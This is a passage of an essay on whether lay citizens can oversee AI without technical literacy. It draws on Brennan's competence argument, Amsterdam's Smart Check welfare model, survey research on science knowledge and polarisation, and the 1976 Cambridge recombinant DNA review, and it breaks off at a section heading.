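# How Much Technical Understanding Democratic Oversight of Advanced AI Requires

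## The question and what would count as an answer

Democratic oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that citizens, or institutions that answer to them, control which AI systems companies and governments build, where they use them and what happens when the systems cause harm. It ranges from a city's software for sorting welfare claims to the pace of frontier AI development, where frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Most citizens lack technical literacy, which is knowledge of how a technology works rather than of what it does to people, but they still have opinions about AI. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) gathered five national polls in which 55% to 77% of American adults said that AI is moving too fast or should slow down.

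The question of whether people with so little technical knowledge can oversee a technology is older than AI. Lay panels have judged genetic engineering, genetically modified crops and nuclear reactors since the 1970s. According to the literacy argument, people cannot oversee what they do not understand, so a society must either educate its public or leave the decisions to experts. According to the substitution argument, a good enough process lets lay people judge well while knowing little about the technology. On this view, balanced briefings, the questioning of experts and similar features are institutional substitutes for the citizens' own technical knowledge.

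### The literacy argument

In *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, the philosopher Jason Brennan (2011) sets out a general requirement of competence, though he is writing about elections, not technology. He imagines three juries in criminal trials. The first ignores the evidence and convicts anyway, the second convicts because of conspiracy theories, and the third convicts a man for being a Muslim. Brennan argues that no government could justly enforce these verdicts, even if they happened to be correct. He draws from this a competence principle, under which it is unjust to take away people's life, liberty or property by force, or to alter their prospects significantly, as a result of a decision made by an incompetent or morally unreasonable body, or in an incompetent or unreasonable way.

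Brennan likens government decisions to verdicts because the state imposes them on people who cannot opt out, and the stakes are high. Voters choose who makes those decisions, so he applies the principle to voters too. He proposes a moderate "epistocracy", which would give the vote only to citizens who show enough competence, for example by passing an exam on basic social science and the candidates.

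David Estlund, a defender of universal suffrage, objects that knowing more does not entitle anyone to rule. A nutritionist may know which diet would be good for someone but still has no right to impose it. Brennan replies that he needs only the weaker claim that incompetence disqualifies people from power, whether or not expertise qualifies them. Estlund also makes the stronger objection that reasonable people disagree about where competence begins and may suspect that those who pass the exam share biases that outweigh their extra knowledge. Brennan takes this seriously enough that he defends restricted suffrage only as less unjust than universal suffrage.

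This argument counts against lay oversight of AI only if nobody can decide competently about AI without knowing how it works. Brennan doesn't make that claim. His exam would cover social science, and he raises the possibility that a voter who knows nothing about the candidates might still be competent if they follow a clever and reasonable sister. His jury analogy even supports lay oversight. The jury in his first example goes wrong because it ignores the trial. Real jurors arrive knowing nothing about the case and usually nothing about ballistics or DNA, and they learn what they need during the trial.

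Other arguments for expert rule concern AI directly, and *Democratizing AI Governance* (Ter-Minassian, 2025) sets them out before recommending a mixed system. One is that scientific truth is established by testing rather than agreement, so equal votes are the wrong tool for finding it. Others are that the public tends to misread ordinary scientific uncertainty, that exaggerated fears and hopes distort what people believe about AI, and that deliberation is slow while the technology moves fast. Ter-Minassian's example is the COVID-19 pandemic, when epidemiological expertise overrode public opinion on lockdowns. This example also shows the argument's limits, since epidemiologists could estimate how many infections a lockdown would prevent but had no special expertise in how many months of schooling that was worth.

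Another option is to teach the overseers about AI. Tech Policy Press' *Earning a social license for transformative AI* describes a representative council of 100 citizens who would spend three months learning the fundamentals of AI before choosing among "constitutions", written principles for how an AI model should behave. Such training is feasible for 100 people but not for a whole electorate. Experts in government and industry would compile the teaching material, so the council's understanding of AI would still depend on an institution that its members had to trust.

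### The substitution argument

Some replies to Brennan accept his standard but dispute who must do the work of meeting it. *Democratic Legitimacy and the Competence Obligation* accepts that voters have a duty to be competent, but argues that they could easily meet it if political parties met their own obligation to be sound. Advocates of citizen deliberation make a similar argument about mini-publics, which are small groups of citizens, usually drawn by lottery to mirror the population, who learn about an issue, discuss it and report a judgement.

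The political theorist Hélène Landemore argues in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (2026) that what AI is for, and what it should never do, are questions for the public and not only for economists, policymakers and technology leaders. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Landemore and Audrey Tang add that evaluators, the technical bodies that test AI systems for dangerous abilities, cannot reassure rival companies or governments as long as the companies define the risk thresholds.

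Two claims are involved here, and a reader can accept one without the other. The modest claim is that many decisions about AI are less technical than they look. Ter-Minassian agrees but insists that good governance still requires understanding some core ideas, such as how developers train a model and how robust the result is. The bolder claim is that where technical facts do matter, citizens can get them from experts without becoming experts. The substitution argument is most open to criticism on this second claim, because people who cannot check what they are told depend on whoever picked the witnesses and wrote the briefing, and may receive somebody else's opinion instead of knowledge.

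A separate criticism concerns people who are not on the panel. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and democratic publics* holds that research on AI and democracy relies too heavily on lotteries and deliberation, and should turn to enduring publics and how they shape collective behaviour. A panel that disbands after a few weekends may judge well but leave the rest of the population no better informed.

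### Three tasks and three kinds of knowledge

Oversight involves setting aims and acceptable risk, judging whether a system meets them, and holding institutions to account afterwards. Part of the disagreement comes from treating these as a single activity. Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, divides oversight in nearly the same way. In Xiyue's account, citizens' assemblies (mini-publics of typically 40 to 150 people) are suited to setting values and later reviewing what institutions did. Diagnosing a technical incident calls for specialists, speed and sometimes secrecy. In emergencies officials must act quickly, but an assembly can help set limits on their actions in advance.

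Knowledge also comes in different kinds: how a technology works, what its effects are and which policies are available, and whom to believe when supposed experts disagree. A welfare office's risk score illustrates how the tasks require these kinds of knowledge.

In 2019 Amsterdam began to design Smart Check, a model that scored welfare applications for the likelihood of serious errors. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, describes the project. The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, and the model scored each application using 15 characteristics, such as the applicant's assets and earlier benefits. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator, who could demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home.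 The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find more real errors among them.

It also wanted the model to be fair, and here somebody had to say what fairness meant. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* compares four measures for the city's original model:

| Measure | What it counts | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
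| Statistical parity | People flagged, as a share of the whole group | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False positive share | People wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | People wrongly flagged, as a share of those who warranted no investigation | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| False discovery rate | People wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |

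Dutch applicants fared worse under the model by the false discovery rate, because flags against them were more often wrong, but non-Dutch applicants fared worse by every other measure. The measures conflict for arithmetical reasons. If a model flags the same share of two groups, and the same share of those flags are wrong in each, it wrongly flags the same share of each group. But if a smaller share of one group is blameless, the wrongful flags in that group are spread over proportionally fewer people, so each blameless member is more likely to be flagged. City officials chose to equalise the false positive share to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

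That was a choice about values. Making it well requires knowing what an investigation does to a family, and very little about machine learning. Some technical knowledge is still necessary, because a person who thinks fairness is a single measurable property will not notice there is a choice to make.

The city's Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups, relied mostly on knowledge of effects. Its members spoke for the people affected and were not chosen by lottery to mirror the city, so it was not a mini-public. Officials presented the model's purpose, data and bias analysis to the council in late 2021, and in March 2022 it advised them to stop. According to the city's project page on Openresearch.amsterdam, the council objected that treating age as a risk factor was discriminatory, that processing so much personal data to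 catch a small share of irregular applications was disproportionate, and that the city was running algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control. None of these objections depends on how the model computed a score. The developers removed some variables, including age, and continued. Their project manager thought the council was too emotional ever to agree, and one member recalled distrusting the plan from the start, so the advice may have come more from long experience of the welfare system than from the briefing.

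Judging whether the model met its aim was specialist work. The original version wrongly flagged applicants of non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those of Western nationality. Data scientists reweighted the training data, and most of that gap disappeared. But in a 2023 pilot on nearly 1,600 real applications, the bias reversed. The model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than others, and women 22% more often than men. Lay people could not have found this by discussing it, because finding it took outcome data for each group. The specialists had not foreseen it either. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination* (2026), the researcher Hilde Weerts makes the general point that one can only really establish discrimination once it has occurred.

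Anyone outside the project also had to decide whom to believe. The consulting firm Deloitte and the city's data protection officer had approved Smart Check, while Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, wanted it stopped. Accounts of the pilot also conflict. The Openresearch.amsterdam page reports that the model appeared to outperform the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The journalists found that it flagged more people than intended and was no better than caseworkers at identifying faulty applications. Lighthouse Reports published their code and data, which is some reason to prefer their version, but they too had to rely on totals the city computed, because data protection law kept the individual records closed.

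Accountability required every kind of knowledge, but less of each. In November 2023 the responsible alderman, Rutger Groot Wassink, ended the pilot because the city could not rule out discrimination. Two parties on the city council asked for a technical session, and the following April the council endorsed the decision. Councillors needed to know what officials had promised, what the tests had found and how far to trust them, but not how to build the model. Public records help with this. For example, the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry gives Smart Check's purpose, its impact assessments and its status as out of use.

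Still, councillors had heard about the pilot only in the month it was due to launch. One of them, Elisabeth IJmker, worried that the city's many careful protocols had obscured the question of whether profiling welfare applicants is justified at all. Bias also remained after the pilot ended, because applications went back to caseworkers who, by the city's own analysis, wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often, just as the model had done in the pilot.

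### How a mini-public runs

In *Good practice principles for deliberative processes for public decision making*, a chapter for the OECD, an intergovernmental economic policy body, Claudia Chwalisz recommends that a public authority word its question neutrally and in plain language, and publicly commit to respond to the participants' recommendations or act on them. A team at arm's length from the authority should then run the deliberative process and have the final say over its design. Where needed, a board whose members hold differing views should oversee the team.

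Recruitment begins with mailings and calls to a random sample of roughly 10,000 to 30,000 people, according to *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026). A lottery among those who volunteer then selects a panel of about 30 to 200. The lottery is stratified, which means that it fills quotas for traits such as age, gender and socioeconomic status so that the panel resembles the population. Politicians and people with a personal or professional stake cannot join. Pay and childcare make it easier for others to attend. Stratification corrects the panel only for traits that organisers measure. People who distrust politics may decline whatever their age or income, which is one reason some organisers also balance the panel by attitude.

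In the briefing stage, members receive written evidence, then hear from experts and advocates and question them. Chwalisz recommends that members choose some of the speakers. Most of the substitution happens at this stage. A briefing can supply facts about effects and policy options, and questioning lets members watch experts answer one another, which gives them some basis for deciding whom to believe.

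Trained facilitators then lead the discussion, alternating small groups with sessions of the whole panel and making sure that quiet members speak. Seating plans mix people of different backgrounds and attitudes. Chwalisz sets a norm of at least four full days in person. At the end the members vote or write a report, and they should have the final say over its wording. According to Kyi and colleagues, organisers often pass on only recommendations that more than 75% of members support. Most authorities can reject the recommendations, though some must give reasons.

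The formats vary around this pattern. A citizens' jury has 12 to 25 members who hear witnesses over a few days and answer a question they are given. In a consensus conference, a Danish invention, about 15 lay people choose the questions, examine experts in public and write a joint report. In a deliberative poll, researchers survey a random sample before and after briefing and discussion, often alongside a control group, and publish the change in answers rather than a joint report.

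### Four tests

A smoothly run process can still produce a poor judgement. The OECD's 2021 evaluation guidelines cover how organisers set up and conduct a deliberative process, and leave its long-term impact and wider effects to further research. We need evidence about the judgement itself to decide between the literacy argument and the substitution argument, and the same four tests apply to every case. The fair comparison is with whoever would otherwise decide, which is rarely a panel of engineers. In Amsterdam, for example, the elected councillors also needed a technical session.

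Did the participants understand the considerations that mattered most to the decision? For Smart Check, they needed to know roughly how rare fraud was (the Participation Council put it at about 3% of applications), how an investigation harms an innocent person, and that measures of fairness conflict. Knowing how the scoring algorithm worked mattered much less. Quizzes before and after a briefing give some evidence of understanding, but a panel can do well on a quiz and miss the main considerations, or the reverse, so the reasons in its report are better evidence.

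The judgements should be reasoned and stable, and the reasons should connect to the evidence that members heard. It is fine for members to change their minds during the process, since learning ought to change some minds. It is more worrying if they no longer hold their views a month later, or if a second panel with the same briefing would reach a different result.

Evidence on whether participants resist steering by organisers or experts is mixed. Kyi and colleagues cite research in which mini-publics proved hard to manipulate through elite framing. Ter-Minassian reports that some of the 150 members of France's Citizens' Convention on Climate felt that experts were steering them, particularly where expert advice clashed with their own priorities. High agreement doesn't settle the question, because either good argument or a one-sided briefing could produce it. One study that Kyi and colleagues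 cite found more than 90% agreement on three-quarters of the proposals it examined. The best evidence comes from comparing panels that heard different briefings, or from a panel that rejected what its sponsor wanted.

A decision-maker must be able to use the result, so it has to be specific, arrive in time and concern something the authority has the power to change. A result can be usable even if the authority doesn't adopt it. The French convention produced 149 proposals, and the government weakened several of the main ones in its 2021 climate law, but this is better evidence of the government's willingness to act than of the proposals' quality. Amsterdam's developers could act at once on the Participation Council's objection to using age. The council's main advice, to stop altogether, was just as clear, but the city followed it only after a pilot failed.

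## Whether knowing more science improves public judgement

According to the literacy argument, ignorance makes the public judge technology badly. Researchers can test this by checking whether people who know more science judge it better, or at least agree more with scientists and with one another. The best-known version of the argument, the deficit model, attributes resistance to nuclear power or genetic engineering to ignorance and fear, and implies that people would object much less if they understood the science.

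### A weak link between knowledge and approval

Allum, Sturgis and colleagues (2008), in *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures*, tested the model on 193 national surveys from 40 countries, covering the years 1989 to 2004. Respondents had marked statements as true or false, for example that lasers work by focusing sound waves, and had given their views on science in general or on a particular field. For each survey and each field, the researchers fitted an equation:

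attitude = b₀ + b₁ × knowledge + b₂ × gender + b₃ × age + b₄ × education

The key number, b₁, is in its standardised form the difference in attitude associated with a difference of one standard deviation in knowledge, among people of the same gender, age and education. (A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average.) Pooled over 499 estimates, b₁ was 0.08 standard deviations, which implies that differences in knowledge account for less than 1% of the variation in attitude.

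The link between general science knowledge and attitudes was stronger for science as a whole, at 0.14, and about the same for nuclear power. It was close to zero for GM food and slightly negative for environmental science. Knowledge of biology and genetics predicted views of GM food better than general knowledge did, but adding up the model's coefficients gives a link of only about 0.07.

These numbers measure approval, which is not the same as good judgement. One environmental question asked whether modern science would solve environmental problems with little change to our way of life. A well-informed person might reasonably say no, and the scale would count that answer as a less favourable attitude.

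Still, *Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis* (Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues, 2024) found a positive correlation between knowledge of science and attitudes towards it in all but one of 144 countries. Neither study shows that knowledge causes approval, since people who already like science may learn more of it. An average correlation also doesn't show whether knowledgeable people agree with each other. Allum and colleagues cite British research on agricultural biotechnology in which high knowledge was associated with both very positive and very negative views.

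### Division among the well informed

Climate change was a harder test because American opinion on it was already split. In *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012) surveyed a representative sample of 1,540 American adults. Respondents rated the risk from climate change from 0 to 10, took a science quiz and solved 14 word problems that tested numeracy, the ability to use quantitative information. Higher scorers worried slightly less about climate change, whereas the deficit model predicts that they would worry more. The correlation with concern was −0.05 for science literacy and −0.09 for numeracy, where 0 means no relationship and −1 means a perfect inverse one.

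The survey also measured people's worldviews. "Hierarchical individualists", who respect social rank and dislike collective interference with commerce, rated the risk of climate change at 3.15 on average. "Egalitarian communitarians", who distrust industry and want more attention to collective needs, rated it at 7.4. This gap was wider among high scorers, whereas it should have been narrower if better reasoning freed people from their group's outlook. Higher scores were associated with slightly more concern among egalitarian communitarians (a correlation of 0.08) and slightly less among hierarchical individualists (−0.12). Views on nuclear power followed the same pattern.

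These correlations are tiny compared with the gap of more than four points between the groups. Scientific skill contributed little to the division, but it did nothing to close it, which is a problem for the deficit model.

Drummond and Fischhoff (2017), in *Individuals with greater science literacy and education have more polarized beliefs*, looked for the same pattern on six topics in the 2006 and 2010 rounds of the General Social Survey, a large national survey of Americans. They used three measures of education: the highest qualification a person held, whether the person had taken science courses at both school and college, and a science quiz. The table shows whether the gap between liberals and conservatives was wider among people who scored higher on each measure.

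| Topic | Respondents | General education | Science courses | Science quiz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stem cell research | 985 | Wider | Wider | Wider |
| The Big Bang | 2,058 | Wider | Wider | No clear difference |
| Human evolution | 2,058 | Wider | Wider | Wider |
| Climate change | 141 | No clear difference | Wider | Wider |
| Nanotechnology | 832 | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference |
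| GM food | 835 | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference |

The effects varied a lot in size. On evolution, each step towards the conservative end of a seven-point scale lowered the odds of accepting the science, and by about a further quarter among people who had taken the science courses. On stem cells, the combined effect of politics and quiz score explained about 2% of the variation that the other factors did not explain. The figure for climate change was nearly 10%, but it comes from only 141 people.

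Nanotechnology and GM food are the most relevant cases for AI oversight, because they are new technologies whose debates didn't become part of a larger political or religious conflict. On these topics, educated liberals and conservatives were no further apart than less educated ones. That suggests citizens can learn about a new technology without becoming more divided, as long as parties and churches haven't yet taken well-known sides.

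Pennycook, Bago and McPhetres argue in *Science Beliefs, Political Ideology, and Cognitive Sophistication* that researchers have generalised from a few unusual topics. They asked two American samples, of 691 and 1,018 people, about 17 issues that a separate group had rated as politically divisive, including vaccines, nuclear power, homeopathy and GM food. Across all 17, science knowledge correlated with accepting the scientific position at 0.36 in one sample and 0.37 in the other. The correlations with political ideology were weaker, at −0.14 and −0.15, with conservatives slightly less accepting.

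The comparison somewhat overstates the importance of knowledge relative to ideology. The researchers chose some issues on which they expected liberals to side with science and more on which they expected conservatives to, so the effects of political leaning partly cancel out in the total. On the four issues where they expected liberals to side with science (climate change, evolution, the Big Bang and a question about gender), ideology was the stronger predictor, at −0.46 and −0.32, compared with 0.18 and 0.20 for knowledge.

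Their test of reasoning skill is more telling, because if skilled reasoners use their skill to defend their side, skill should push Democrats and Republicans in opposite directions. This happened on none of the 17 issues in the first sample. In the second, it happened on climate change, evolution and the Big Bang, the topics earlier researchers had studied most. (Nearly half of the second sample failed an attention check, and the researchers kept them in, contrary to their plan.) Polarisation among the well informed therefore seems real but confined to a few long-running disputes. On most issues, people who reason well or know more science are somewhat more likely to accept what scientists have found.

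Better-informed people can also hold more accurate beliefs and be more divided. *Understanding factual belief polarization* cites research in which well-informed government officials held more accurate beliefs than ordinary citizens but, on some issues, followed their party preference more closely.

### Giving people the facts about nanotechnology

Surveys cannot show whether knowledge changes people's views or their views lead them to seek knowledge. In the 2000s the few Americans who had heard of nanotechnology tended to like it, and many observers expected everyone else to like it more as they learned about it. Kahan, Braman and colleagues tested this with an experiment on 1,862 Americans. They reported it in *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* (2008) and in a journal article the next year, *Cultural Cognition of the Risks and Benefits of Nanotechnology*.

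About 1,500 participants read only a two-sentence definition. About 350 others also read a paragraph on benefits, such as stronger materials and new treatments for disease, and a paragraph on risks, such as harm from inhaled particles and invisible monitoring devices. Everyone then said whether the risks or the benefits were greater, and by how much.

The extra information divided people by worldview and did not make them more favourable to nanotechnology overall. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Nanotechnology* (2008) reports that people with pro-commerce values tended to conclude from the balanced text that the benefits outweighed the risks, while egalitarian readers tended towards the opposite view. Kahan and colleagues also concluded that familiarity had not caused the favourable views in earlier surveys. People with individualistic values were more likely both to learn about nanotechnology and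 to like it.

This looks inconsistent with Drummond and Fischhoff, who found no sign that education divided people on the same technology. But they compared people with more and less schooling, most of whom had probably never thought about nanotechnology, and they measured politics and religion rather than worldview. The experiment instead showed people arguments and immediately asked for their opinion. Even when arguments divide a group, most of its members may not harden their views. *Contested science* tracked how people changed their minds after reading evidence. Only 8.8% became more extreme in their existing view on nanotechnology, and 11.9% did on climate change. People who better understood how they interpreted the evidence were less likely to become more extreme.

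### Loyalty to a group or trust in different sources

Kahan and colleagues explain the division by identity-protective reasoning, in which people interpret evidence in ways that keep their beliefs in line with their group's. A worker at an Oklahoma oil refinery who voices alarm about climate change may lose friends, but their opinion has no effect on the climate. Siding with the group is therefore safer for the individual, even if it is bad for everyone when millions do it. People who are good with numbers are better at finding evidence for their side and explaining away the rest. The researchers present this explanation as provisional and still in need of experiments.

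The rival explanation doesn't require any loyalty. People start with different beliefs about who is honest and competent, and weigh what they hear accordingly. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows how this can divide them:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a statement would be if what it claims were true than if it were false. Suppose Ana and Ben both think a new technology is equally likely to be dangerous or safe. A government scientist calls it dangerous. Ana trusts government scientists and thinks this one is four times as likely to say that if the technology is dangerous as if it is safe, so her odds of danger become 4 to 1, or 80%. Ben thinks government scientists call everything dangerous, so his ratio is 1 and he stays at 50%. Then an industry scientist calls the technology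 safe. Ben trusts industry scientists as much as Ana trusts government ones, so he falls to 20%. Ana doesn't trust them and stays at 80%. They disagree after hearing the same balanced testimony, even though neither was motivated to reach a particular conclusion.

Different opinions about the technology would not be enough to produce this. If Ana and Ben trusted the two scientists equally, the statements would cancel out and leave both opinions unchanged. The trust explanation also accounts for the greater division among well-informed people, because those who follow an issue closely have heard more statements from the sources they trust.

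Since both explanations predict the correlations that Kahan and colleagues found, more surveys of the same kind won't separate them. One experiment would record people's starting beliefs and their trust in each source, show them evidence, and compare how much their beliefs changed with the change that Bayes' rule implies. If people moved further towards their group's position than their stated trust could justify, that would point to identity protection. Another experiment would keep the evidence the same and change the stakes, such as by paying for accurate answers or hiding the answers from peers. The trust explanation gives no reason for this to narrow the gap between groups. If the gap did narrow, identity would be the more likely cause, although some people may have given survey answers they didn't believe in order to support their side.

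Existing evidence only partly settles the question. In two further studies, Pennycook and colleagues told participants to evaluate arguments about climate change as partisans. If skilled reasoners are better at defending a side, they should have polarised most under these instructions, but skill was, if anything, associated with less polarisation. This counts against Kahan's account, though a researcher's instruction is a weak substitute for the fear of losing one's friends. A research brief on the Pew Charitable Trusts website (2009) describes a second nanotechnology experiment, in which people responded less to what experts knew than to the values they thought the experts held. That fits the trust explanation, but people may also distrust an expert because they oppose the expert's position. To rule this out, participants would have to rate the expert before learning that position.

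Organisers of a mini-public do not need to wait for the answer. Kahan and colleagues recommend using communicators from a range of cultural backgrounds. This should help whichever account is right, because it gives each member a source they can trust and makes a conclusion look less like one camp's position.

### Confidence, and knowing whom to believe

Drummond and Fischhoff also raise the possibility that learning increases people's confidence faster than it increases their knowledge. GM food is an example of confidence without knowledge. In *Extreme opponents of genetically modified foods know the least*, Fernbach, Light and colleagues (2019) asked people how they felt about GM food and how well they understood it, then tested them on general science, including five questions about genetics. CU Boulder's *Genetically modified food opponents know less than they think, research finds* (2019)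 reports more than 2,000 participants from the United States and Europe.

Fernbach and colleagues found that the strongest opponents of genetically modified foods rated their own understanding highest but scored lowest on tests of scientific knowledge. Among strong opponents, those who thought they knew more tended to know less. The results were similar in representative samples from the United States, France and Germany, and for gene therapy, but not for climate change.

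This makes it harder to raise literacy by offering information to the public, because people who think they already understand an issue have little reason to look for more. A mini-public partly avoids the problem, since its members have agreed in advance to hear the evidence. However, the result does not show that the opponents were wrong. A genetics quiz doesn't cover who owns the seeds or whether shops should label the food, and someone might object to GM food on those grounds without knowing anything about DNA.

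General science knowledge seems to help people decide whom to believe. *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief* describes a study in which participants read a scientific claim that a critic disputed. They believed the claim less when the critic had relevant expertise (by 0.32 standard deviations) and when the critic had no vested interest (by 0.21). Only participants with higher science literacy responded to either fact about the critic.

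This supports the literacy argument where the substitution argument is weakest, since the people who knew the least science were also the worst at judging whom to believe. But the participants were reading alone. In a citizens' jury, an organiser can require witnesses to declare their interests, and a member who misses the significance of a consultancy fee may hear another member ask about it.

### What counts as knowing about AI

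For AI, the relationship may instead be negative. In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (2025), Stephanie Tully, Chiara Longoni and Gil Appel combined cross-country data with six further studies and found that people who knew less about AI were generally more willing to use it. Differences in people's views of AI's capability or ethics did not explain this. The researchers argue that AI seems magical to people who don't know how it works, and that the resulting awe makes it attractive, especially for tasks that seem to need human qualities.

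If these findings are right, teaching people how AI works could make them less keen on it, which is the opposite of what the deficit model implies. But the findings concern willingness to use AI products, and someone may be happy to let a chatbot write a poem and still want strict limits on what its developer can release. The findings therefore provide little evidence about who would judge AI policy well.

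Measures of AI literacy have a similar limitation. Lund and Teel (2026), in *AI Literacy*, compared four frameworks for teaching it, from the US Department of Labor, Penn State University, UNESCO, and the European Commission with the OECD. All four focus on operating AI tools, checking their output and using them responsibly. Some describe learners as "co-creators" or "ethical stewards", but according to Lund and Teel none seriously addresses how citizens might take part in governing AI. A person could master every skill in these frameworks without knowing whether anyone inspects a model before its release, or who could stop it.

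Lund and Teel want AI literacy to include questioning the assumptions behind a system and taking part in its governance. They argue that this depends less on technical sophistication than on a willingness to ask why a system frames a question as it does and whose knowledge it leaves out. They add that most experts who design large language models do not fully understand how they work, so overseeing AI cannot require full technical understanding. Their argument is conceptual, and they offer no data showing that people with this broader literacy make better decisions. Still, it suggests that a low score on a typical AI literacy test is weak evidence that a citizen is unfit for oversight.

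### Deliberating together or alone

If a mini-public's members learn from its briefing, it is unclear what the discussion adds. Sending people the material to think about at home could save a great deal of money. *Testing the Benefits of Public Deliberation*, by Minozzi, Kennedy and colleagues, compared the two approaches in a 2017 field experiment on immigration reform. Two sitting US senators, Mike Crapo of Idaho and Thom Tillis of North Carolina, helped with the experiment. They did not join the discussions, but participants knew that the researchers would report their views to the senators.

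The researchers randomly assigned constituents to three conditions and analysed the answers of 402 people:

- In public deliberation, 198 people discussed policy options by text in 39 moderated online groups of two to nine, for 45 minutes to an hour.
- In individual deliberation, 102 people worked through the same videos and trade-offs alone, in a questionnaire that made it hard to rush.
- In the control condition, 102 people had access to the same material but could skip it.

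Participants afterwards answered 41 survey questions covering nine outcomes, including factual knowledge, trust in government and whether they thought they had changed their minds. Across all of these, individual deliberation scored 3.3 percentage points above the control condition and public deliberation 5.8 points above. The largest gains from public deliberation were in people's opinion of the session (10 points, against 4 for individual deliberation), their sense of having changed their minds (9 against 5) and their enthusiasm (9 against 3).

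Group discussion had no such advantage on knowledge. Individual deliberators gained 7 points on a six-question quiz and the groups gained 4, a difference that could be due to chance. So people seem to learn facts from the material itself, as long as something makes them work through it. Talking to others engages them and prompts them to reconsider, or at least to feel that they have.

If the literacy argument is right, less educated people should gain less from the discussion. Minozzi and colleagues found no clear sign of this. Public deliberation beat individual deliberation by 3 points among people without a degree and by 2 points among graduates. But 81% of the participants were graduates, so the estimate for everyone else is imprecise and the study could have missed a moderate disadvantage. Participants also spent only an hour typing about immigration, which is very different from questioning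 experts about a technology for several days. Minozzi and colleagues accept that the costs of public deliberation may exceed benefits of this size.

### From surveys to panels

Kahan's climate survey found a wider gap among science-literate Americans, but this doesn't imply that a mini-public would split further as its members learned. Survey respondents picked up their knowledge in different ways over many years, mostly from sources they chose themselves, while members of a mini-public all work from the same briefing. The finding does imply that recruiting well-educated members would be a poor way to get agreement on an issue that has already become partisan.

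The nanotechnology experiment comes closer to what happens on a panel, because the researchers controlled what people read. Its result should worry anyone who relies on a balanced briefing, since readers of the same two paragraphs drew different conclusions. But they read them alone during a survey that took about ten minutes, and they could not ask how strong the evidence was for any of the risks. The experiment did not test whether an afternoon of such questions would have led them to agree.

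Surveys are more useful for planning. Organisers can use them to predict which worldviews will clash, and therefore which witnesses each side is likely to trust, and to identify who may need extra help. *Conditioning Public Opinion Perceptions by "Survey Methods 101"* reports an experiment in which a short lesson on judging opinion polls helped educated and science-literate people discount bad polls more than it helped others. A briefing could likewise leave a panel's least science-literate members further behind, unless facilitators check what each member has understood.

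A deliberative poll more directly measures what a panel achieves, but a shift in answers still doesn't show that the new answers are better. Someone may rate the risk from climate change 7 out of 10 after reading the evidence carefully, or because they want to agree with friends. We would need to know the person's reasons to tell which, and none of these surveys based its findings on such reasons.

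## Cambridge, Massachusetts, 1976–77: a lay board on genetic engineering

In August 1976 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked a board of residents whether a new kind of genetic research endangered public health. None of them worked in the field. They heard witnesses for months and then explained their conclusions in a written report, so this case, unlike the surveys, shows the reasons behind a lay judgement.

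### How a laboratory plan reached the city council

Recombinant DNA research moves genes between species. As Berger (1978) explains in *Government Regulation of the Pursuit of Knowledge*, researchers use enzymes to cut a piece of DNA from any organism and join it to DNA from a bacterium, then put the hybrid back into the bacterium, which copies it each time it divides. Biologists hoped to learn what individual genes do and to produce scarce drugs such as insulin. Some of them worried about the usual host, *Escherichia coli*, because it lives in the human gut. If a transplanted gene made it cause disease and it escaped the laboratory, nobody could recall it.

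Biologists themselves raised the alarm. In 1971 Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, dropped a plan to combine bacterial DNA with a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, after a colleague telephoned to object. In 1974 leading molecular biologists called for a pause in the riskiest experiments. The following February about 150 of them met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed on terms for resuming the work. Fredrickson (1991), who directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH) at the time, recalls in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that an angry public dispute followed. In June 1976 the NIH, which funded most American biomedical research, issued guidelines based largely on the Asilomar discussions.

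The guidelines banned some experiments and sorted the rest by estimated risk into four levels of physical containment. P1 meant an ordinary laboratory. P3 required controlled access and low air pressure, so that air flows into the room rather than out. P4, the type of facility used for biological warfare research, added air locks, showers and the treatment of all waste. The guidelines also covered biological containment, the use of weakened bacteria that struggle to survive outside the laboratory.

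Harvard University wanted a P3 laboratory and announced a public meeting in the classified pages of a local newspaper. The notice mentioned "renovating" space but not recombinant DNA, according to *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025), and few people came. Several Harvard biologists thought the laboratory unsafe, and some worried scientists invited a city councillor, Barbara Ackermann, to watch the university's internal review. In June a weekly newspaper put "Biohazards at Harvard" on its cover. Cambridge's mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who had picked fights with Harvard for years, called a public hearing.

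At the hearing, Vellucci asked the university's delegation to "refrain from using the alphabet" because most people in the room were laypeople (MIT, *Hypothetical Risk*, 1976). After a second hearing in July, the council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, which it later extended, and decided to set up a review board. Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists that opposed the research, complained in *Current Opinion* (1976) that Harvard's representatives had arranged the list of speakers on both sides at both hearings. If the complaint was accurate, the councillors had heard a debate organised by one of the parties.

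### Who sat on the board

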